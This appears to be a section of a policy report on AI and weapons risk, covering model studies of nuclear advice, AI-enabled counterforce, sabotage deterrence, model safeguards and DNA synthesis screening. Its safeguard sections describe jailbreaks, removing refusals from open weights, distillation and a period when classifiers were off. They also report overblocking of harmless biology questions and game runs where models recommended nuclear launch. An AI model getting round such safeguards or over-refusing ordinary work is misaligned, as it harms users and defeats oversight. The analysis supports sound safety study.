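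Comparing one model's results across studies gives stronger evidence about the effect of the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on what a government should do in various situations, with no opponent and no score. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a board game in which launching guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended nuclear use in the first but launched at least 93 percent of the time in every version of the second.

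These studies therefore cannot show what a model would advise a government in a real crisis, but they do show that the advice can depend on details that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Touchent found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent.

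Jensen and colleagues also found that models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model. In Payne's games, such threats usually made the other side escalate. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether experts would have recommended them less often.

### Weapons that can no longer hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by hiding some weapons on submarines and on mobile missile launchers on land. AI could help an attacker find these weapons by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors. It could also help an attacker break into the computer and communication systems that carry launch orders and stop the orders from reaching submarines, which may then never fire.

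Even a false belief that this is about to happen could be dangerous. Suppose a leader wants only to minimise harm to his own country. Striking first makes sense to him if:

chance that the enemy will strike > (harm if we strike first) ÷ (harm if the enemy strikes first)

If both sides can retaliate, striking first barely reduces the harm a country suffers. With invented numbers, a leader might expect harm of 95 if he strikes first, 100 if he waits and the enemy strikes, and 0 if he waits and no attack comes. He would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If he thinks AI has found most of the enemy's weapons, the expected harm from striking first might fall to 30, and he would only have to be more than 30 percent sure. The enemy's leaders can make the same calculation, so they have more reason to fear an attack, and that fear makes them more likely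 to strike first.

This leaves out conscience, diplomacy and much else, but it explains why perceptions matter so much. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, warned in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI might "make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate." Even without expecting to win, the weaker side might put its missiles on higher alert, let local commanders fire without further orders, or use a few weapons early to shock the other side into stopping. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure to use weapons before an attacker can destroy them.

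There are good technical reasons to doubt that such an attack is near. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so submarine hunters depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if a sensor has recorded it. Defenders can also use decoys, and false data still fools AI systems easily. Launchers on land are easier to see, but they can hide in tunnels or move after a satellite has passed.

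The attacker also has to find nearly all of the other side's weapons at once. If a state has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 37 percent. At 95 percent for each, it is 0.6 percent. One surviving missile could destroy a city. These figures assume that each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others', but a new kind of sensor might expose all of them together. An attacker that trusted its missile defences might also accept a few surviving missiles.

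A disarming nuclear strike would have to succeed within minutes, and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran gives some idea of how difficult that would be. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces used AI to help select targets and struck more than 10,000 in four weeks. Iran still had hidden missiles and drones to fire, and American drones had to keep hunting for them.

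Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems are also hard to rely on. An attacker cannot rehearse on the real systems, and governments keep them largely apart from the internet and have backups. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. But a defender who finds an intruder in a command system may not be able to tell spying from preparation for war, so a failed or limited operation could do more harm than a capability that nobody has yet built.

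### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states might refuse to let any country get far ahead in AI, partly because that country might be able to disarm them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy based on this. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running the AI company Scale AI at the time.

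"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals, because it might use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and harm everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project, and AI projects are easy to damage. A rival could begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects such attacks, none should gain from racing for a decisive lead.

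*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already roughly in a position where each can deter the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments say clearly what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities, and find ways to verify what each other's projects are doing.

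The plan requires rivals to know when a project is becoming dangerous. Outsiders can count missiles, but AI Frontiers points out that they can learn little about an AI system beyond the size of its data centres. A better algorithm may leave no outward sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large project in 20 is about to produce a decisive lead, and that intelligence services recognise 90 percent of those projects but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the others. If every alarm led to an attack, about two attacks in three would hit a project that was not about to produce a decisive lead.

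Even with good intelligence, it is hard to know when to act. An early attack may delay the project by only a few months, because the developers can rebuild from their methods and copies of the model. If the attack comes late, the AI may have already spread or begun to strengthen the defences. Mutual assured destruction leaves more room for delay, because a state with secure weapons can still retaliate after an attack. A state relying on sabotage loses if it waits too long, so a nervous government has a reason to act early.

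Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an attack on that country's territory, and a cyberattack on the centre's power supply could look like the start of a larger attack. Supporters can cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium equipment, apparently on behalf of the United States and Israel, without starting a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Stuxnet only slowed its programme.

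Great powers are quite likely to sabotage each other in secret, as the three argue, but it is much less clear that this would keep the peace. The verification the three recommend would help with the worst of these problems, though governments that could agree on reliable inspections might not need to threaten each other with sabotage.

### How much to leave to people

More than 60 specialists discussed AI and nuclear risk at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026. They thought the risk depended heavily on the task. Using AI for weapons research seemed less risky, while using it to advise decision-makers could be extremely risky. One panellist argued that slow human diplomacy helps to calm a crisis, which is a problem for armed forces that value AI mainly for its speed. Many risky uses have safer counterparts. For example, AI that combines early-warning data might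 cause a false alarm, and a safer use would be helping analysts interpret ordinary intelligence.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has published an argument for using AI in one of the areas that worried the roundtable. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) says humans should make every launch decision, but AI models should forecast how an enemy would react. In his example, a model estimates that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, there would be a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. He argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

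Nobody can check whether an AI model accurately forecasts how likely a rival is to respond with nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so there are no past cases to show whether a forecast of 12 percent should have been 2 or 40. Human forecasts have the same weakness, but a precise figure from a computer may seem more reliable than an adviser's guess. A model could still usefully suggest reactions that planners had missed, without attaching probabilities to them.

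AI Frontiers argues that human decisions remain the greater danger. It says leaders will not give up the most important choice of their lives, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. It sees greater risk in an arms race, mistakes caused by deception or overconfidence, and weapons that leave less time to think. Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, it says, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

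This argument is convincing about who will give the order, but less convincing about AI's influence on that decision. The same commentary notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In a crisis lasting minutes, those ideas might well come from an AI system, because it can produce them fastest.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The American commitment is unusually broad on paper, because the country's 2022 nuclear policy keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision,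 according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute.

The wording of promises to keep humans in control varies between countries, and states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight, according to SIPRI (2025). A person who has five minutes to approve an AI's recommendation is formally in control, but a promise of human control is worth much less if that person has no independent information and no time to question the recommendation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a little time and enough doubt to judge, correctly, that a computer warning of American missiles was false.

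The nuclear powers do not seem eager for outside rules either. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. Audits could at least show whether the people nominally in control can still disagree with the system. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and the association sees little serious dialogue that might lead governments to agree to such checks.

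## Safeguards in AI models and the limits set by open weights

An AI developer can make misuse harder by controlling what a model learns, which questions it answers, who may use it and who can copy its weights (its parameters). These controls matter more for biology than for nuclear weapons, where the scarcity of fissile material is the main barrier. Most of the controls work only while the model stays on the developer's computers.

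| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Makes the model decline dangerous requests | Users can sometimes talk the model round | Further training can remove it |
| Classifiers | Block dangerous questions and answers | Stop some honest users and miss some dangerous ones | Users can run the model without them |
| Account monitoring | Lets staff find and ban suspicious users | Banned users may return | The developer sees nothing |
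| Vetted access | Gives approved researchers fuller help | An approved person may be dangerous | Everyone has access |
| Filtered training data | Keeps dangerous material out of the model | Also removes some useful science | Much of the protection remains |
| Security for the weights | Stops others from copying the model | A capable state may get through | Nothing is left to protect |

### Refusals and classifiers

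Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples and reinforcing refusals. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and the model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse. But the same network has to be both helpful and careful, and a persuasive user can sometimes get it to answer a request it should refuse.

A classifier is a check outside the model itself. Anthropic trains its biology classifiers to follow written rules about what to allow and what to block, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The rules are hard to write because dangerous requests and ordinary research often look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore also blocks a "safety margin" of requests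 that are very probably harmless. Widening this margin stops more dangerous requests but frustrates more honest users.

Classifiers protect better against a long project than against a single question. Suppose a classifier blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who needs one answer and tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting it. If the company suspends an account after five blocks, the chance falls to 23 percent. Someone who needs ten separate answers has practically no chance of getting them all before the fifth block.

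The attempts stop being independent if somebody finds a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers and found none, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The company thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can step in before anyone uses them widely.

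In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other testers, and doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what is possible. If so, a well-funded state team might do at least as well. He also questions how much reassurance to take from classifiers that mainly stop long projects. An attacker might be stuck at only one point, where a single good answer could be enough.

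### One model in two forms

Fable and Mythos are the public and restricted versions of the same model and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. Fewer than 5 percent of all sessions involved such a switch for any reason. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

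Biologists met the limits much more often than average. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes a user's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

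On 7 August 2026 Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, cut the number of biology questions triggering a fallback by about 85 percent. Anthropic had consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail. The change mainly helps people who ask about symptoms, test results or schoolwork, and it lets the model help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks.

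Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the reduction more narrowly, as 85 percent fewer blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither account reports how many additional dangerous requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one, which is the number that matters most for security. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

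Professional researchers gained much less. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, now Opus 5. These researchers lose more when the gap between the two models is wider, and it seems to have grown. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of computer-based research, Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent and Opus 5 scored 29.0, so researchers limited to Opus lost little on that kind of work. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 52.6 percent. The comparison is rough, because the safeguards were on during the test and Opus 5 took over any biology tasks they caught. A wider gap also means that the safeguards deny more to an attacker, so their benefit tends to grow along with the loss to researchers.

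### Access for vetted researchers

Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give approved researchers access to Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while keeping the other safeguards on. In September 2026, the company had enrolled its first participants and was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. By 9 November, it had expanded the programme and was inviting applications, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

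Vetting makes users identifiable, so anyone who misuses the model could lose their career. It also lets a company keep strict limits for the public without shutting out all biologists. But credentials are much easier to check than intentions. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed. Vetting is also likely to favour large institutions in friendly countries over small laboratories in poor countries, where an outbreak may start.

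### Watching accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, because each question looks harmless by itself. For this reason, Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Investigators could then look for patterns and study new jailbreaks.

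Customers objected, and in September Anthropic changed the policy. Under the new system, businesses will store the data on infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. These changes improve privacy, and most large firms are unlikely places to build a weapon, but Anthropic will be less able to spot a dangerous employee at a customer's firm.

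Banning users has limits too. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but that total covers violations of every kind and does not show how many involved biology. A banned user may also soon return, as happened in one of Anthropic's biological cases.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Even a good classifier works only where it is switched on. AI companies pay people to converse with their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the classifiers against biological weapons had not covered the platforms used for this work.

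The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less skilled attackers the protections were meant for.

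Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything these people had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been dual-use.

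The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is probably right, since few people want to make such weapons and nearly all of the period came before the first Mythos model. The review is weakest for the exercises, because participants were supposed to ask dangerous questions and an attacker would have looked like everyone else. Finding nothing in 30 of the 378 conversations would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with about 34 of the 378 being concerning.

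Anthropic now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a few contractors had gained access in April to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks of that access. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

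Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had avoided the classifiers altogether rather than found a jailbreak. Companies therefore need to check where their safeguards run as well as how well they work. An outside audit could help, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of the risk report but has not done so. No rival has published a comparable account of gaps in its own safeguards, according to The Next Web, so Anthropic's candour is not evidence that it is worse than other companies.

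### Theft and imitation

Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for keeping its security at a level that leaves nation-state attacks out of scope. This is a serious weakness because states are also best placed to use such a model to develop new weapons. But a state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them secret, so theft would help lone attackers less than open publication would.

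A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic says that people often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that they could release the copy without adequate safeguards. Fable sends suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model. Its biology limits should also keep much of its most advanced biology out of any copy, but the copy would still gain general skill at reasoning and research.

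### How long a closed model's safeguards buy

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can correct a mistake after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch and later restored it. Lawfare reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal. Nobody can suspend access to an open-weight model this way, and anyone with modest technical skill can train away its refusals. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it.

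How long safeguards on closed models can delay misuse therefore depends on how far behind the open models are. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, puts the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, close to its earlier estimate of three.

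Other measurements give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune models to public ones. The lag was once much longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, estimates that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and with GPT-4o seven months after its release.

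By Raschka's figure, the best open model in early December 2026 performs about as well as the best closed models of early September. If the lag is ten months, it matches those of February. Both dates are well after May 2025, when Anthropic first thought a model needed stronger protections against weapons misuse. If open models' ability in biology has kept pace with their general ability, anyone can now download a model that Anthropic or OpenAI would release only with classifiers in place.

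General tests are a poor guide to a model's biological capabilities, however, and few developers of open models publish anything better. OpenAI ran a more useful test before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as possible and found that even that copy did not reach its High threshold. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger open models of late 2026, but the method is still right because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards.

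An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards can turn to the best open model, so the safeguards can deny him only the abilities that the open model lacks. They remain useful because each new closed model brings abilities that no open model has yet, but they only delay access to any particular ability. If a closed model in January 2027 could guide a beginner through an entire project, an open model might do the same by April, or by November if the longer estimate is right. Three months is enough time to warn laboratories and suppliers, but rarely enough to pass a law or develop a vaccine.

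Open models could also fall further behind closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that in the long run, the gap depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue from AI pays for further investment. Closed developers may also gain an advantage by training on feedback from their many users.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data could protect an open model even after its release, because nobody can extract knowledge that the model never acquired. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about such threats, with no noticeable loss of unrelated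 abilities.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on as many as 300 million tokens of relevant text, equal to a few thousand books. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with protections added after the main training. A lone attacker would struggle to collect and prepare so much text, though a state could probably manage it.

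Filtering limits what a model knows, but the study found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. This matters more for today's AI agents than it did for chatbots, because agents can search and read for themselves. The models in the study were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be able to use the remaining biology to infer some of what the filter removed. Filters can miss dangerous documents, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., December 2025) warns that even a few could be enough, because larger models learn more from each example.

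Shilov and colleagues propose training a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a separate set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. They removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring it took seven times as many training steps as it did when a common method was used to remove the knowledge after training. If the technique worked on a frontier model, a company could give vetted scientists the full version and everyone else a version without that knowledge. Fable still has the knowledge and relies on classifiers to keep it from users.

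Biological design tools are harder to safeguard because they are trained only on biology. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker might also ruin the tool for medicine. Righetti and colleagues describe a small test suggesting that these tools' safeguards may also be easier to undo.

### The case for openness

Open weights let scientists outside the company examine a model's parameters directly, test new safeguards, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. *Deep Ignorance* published its models for this reason. With a closed model, outsiders have only the access the company gives them, and the company may change or retire the model before anyone can check a result.

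Open weights also widen access. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and a virologist in a country that Anthropic does not serve can use one without hiding his location. Closed models exclude many people who would work on vaccines and outbreak detection.

The strongest argument for open weights may be that if a handful of companies control the best AI, they and their governments can decide who uses it and for what. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 cut off every customer at once and protected nobody from open models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, from the same launch, that it would limit Fable's help with developing competing AI models without telling the users affected. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but customers could not tell whether a poor answer was the model's best or the result of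 a deliberate restriction. Willison believes this was the first time Anthropic had announced a hidden limit of this kind.

These are good reasons to want capable open models, but few of them require a model to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers could keep most of the benefits by filtering out that narrow area and testing a deliberately misused copy before release. A model that only matches existing open ones adds little danger, while the first to reach a new level of biological ability may add a great deal. Waiting a few months before releasing that first model, to see how people misuse closed models of similar ability, would delay researchers somewhat, but releasing it too early would be irreversible.

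## Defences outside the AI model

Safeguards on AI models mostly delay misuse, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. An attacker with a capable model still needs to obtain materials and avoid detection, and other people will try to contain any release. Some defences, such as vaccines, work only once someone has identified the agent. Others, such as masks, work against nearly any airborne agent, so they matter most against a new one.

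### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA and RNA from companies that make them to order. In *synthesis screening*, the company checks each order before filling it. Software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that person's work.

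*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening back to 2002, when scientists made a virus chemically and showed that the technology could be misused. In 2009 leading suppliers formed a consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American government issued guidance in 2010, but it was voluntary.

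AI can make screening software less effective. In a 2025 study in the journal *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that the software did not reliably recognise proteins of concern that AI had altered. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) notes that the researchers then helped to improve the software. Developers will probably have to keep improving it as design tools get better. Customer checks don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

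The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a trial system built by Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. Only tools whose developers cooperate would add the watermark, so it may do more to help suppliers clear honest customers than to catch attackers.

The coverage of screening is a bigger problem than its accuracy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many suppliers work in countries whose governments have never addressed screening.

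*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. The targets are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also include low costs for honest customers and enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. These targets are ambitious for an industry in which most suppliers' practices are unknown.

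### What the law requires of suppliers

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA (detailed in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy it from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the 2024 framework that the new policy replaces, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

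The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their institution.

Few of these requirements are in effect yet, because they phase in until October 2027. They also apply only to federally funded buyers, and a lone attacker is unlikely to be one. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

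王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports expert reactions collected by *Science* magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace them.

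Congress could close the funding gap. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a bill that would make screening mandatory (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for such a law in an open letter in June (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AI companies have an interest in placing the burden on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the letter too. Those manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a universal rule, since it would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. As of early December, no such bill has become law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes for one early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

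Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission has proposed a biotechnology law that would make screening mandatory, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The European Parliament and the member states must adopt the proposal before it binds anyone. American rules may still have some effect abroad, since foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think this could spread screening without a treaty.

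### Controls on pathogens and research

Older American rules cover pathogens that laboratories already hold. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories with listed pathogens or toxins must register, and the people who handle them must pass a security check, whoever pays for the work. Export controls restrict sales of some materials and equipment to other countries. These rules have the force of law, but they depend on lists, so a new agent may fall outside them. Biological equipment is also harder to control than nuclear equipment because much of it is common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that regulators lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

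*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. It defines this research by its likely result rather than by a list of pathogens, so the ban also covers agents that don't exist yet, including mirror-image organisms. Before a project that might have such a result can receive federal money, an independent body must review it, normally within 90 days.

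The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research still permits purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on an American list of concerns. A scientist may therefore use AI to design an agent that the policy would forbid him to make with federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor this area. The rules mostly don't cover private research, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would take new legislation.

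Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Whether they are right depends largely on the reviewers, because studying how a pathogen might change can help vaccine designers, and a cautious committee could block such research as easily as it blocks reckless work.

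### Government testing of AI models

Testing AI models before release is formally voluntary in the United States. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Also in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

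According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable. The worry then was mainly about hacking. SecureBio thinks improvising would be more dangerous in biology, where a model's abilities are harder to measure and no single test result shows when it has become dangerous. It also points out that developers often decide what outside testers may examine, and that they don't have to act on the findings.

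SecureBio proposes that the government require independent biological testing of every model it buys or uses, and give some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit to testing and fix the problems found. It also wants standard tests and a national system that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. SecureBio carries out such tests itself, so it has an interest in whether these proposals are adopted. But its complaint about the lack of independent testing fits Mythos 5.1, whose biology verdict no outside body checked.

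The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice that helps them comply lists biological and nuclear weapons among those risks. In Britain, AISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

### Blocking individuals and deterring states

A RAND report from August 2026 (lead author Steph Guerra) tries to combine many of these measures. It proposes nine measures to restrict information or materials, detect misuse, or deter attackers. The report covers only attacks at least about ten times as severe as COVID-19 and focuses on preventing a release.

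According to ScholarPeer's summary, the RAND team sorted attackers into six types and found that those easier to block tend to be harder to deter. A lone attacker with little training depends on outside help and ordinary suppliers, so cutting him off from both may be enough to stop him. A state can usually do without them, so other countries mostly have to persuade it that an attack would not be worth the consequences.

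This division is convincing at the extremes, but a rich sect that wants the world to end, much like Aum Shinrikyo, is a difficult case in the middle. It could get round some restrictions and would not fear punishment. The best hope of stopping such a group is probably to notice it in time. The report recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, since each may see only a harmless-looking fragment. Pooling would also show the police many innocent researchers' questions and purchases, so it needs strict rules about who can search the data.

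For states, the main legal barrier is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, unlike the nuclear treaty. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* adds that the convention predates today's AI and is poorly suited to it. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Guerra's team therefore counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. If a country can contain an outbreak quickly, an enemy has less to gain from starting one.

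Guerra told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She wants large new collections of biological data for medicine, with only legitimate scientists allowed access to the parts that are easiest to misuse. The experts the Federation of American Scientists consulted in January also favoured layered defences, and many were confident they could reduce the risk now. But several of the RAND measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build, roughly the time since ChatGPT was released.

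### Noticing an outbreak early

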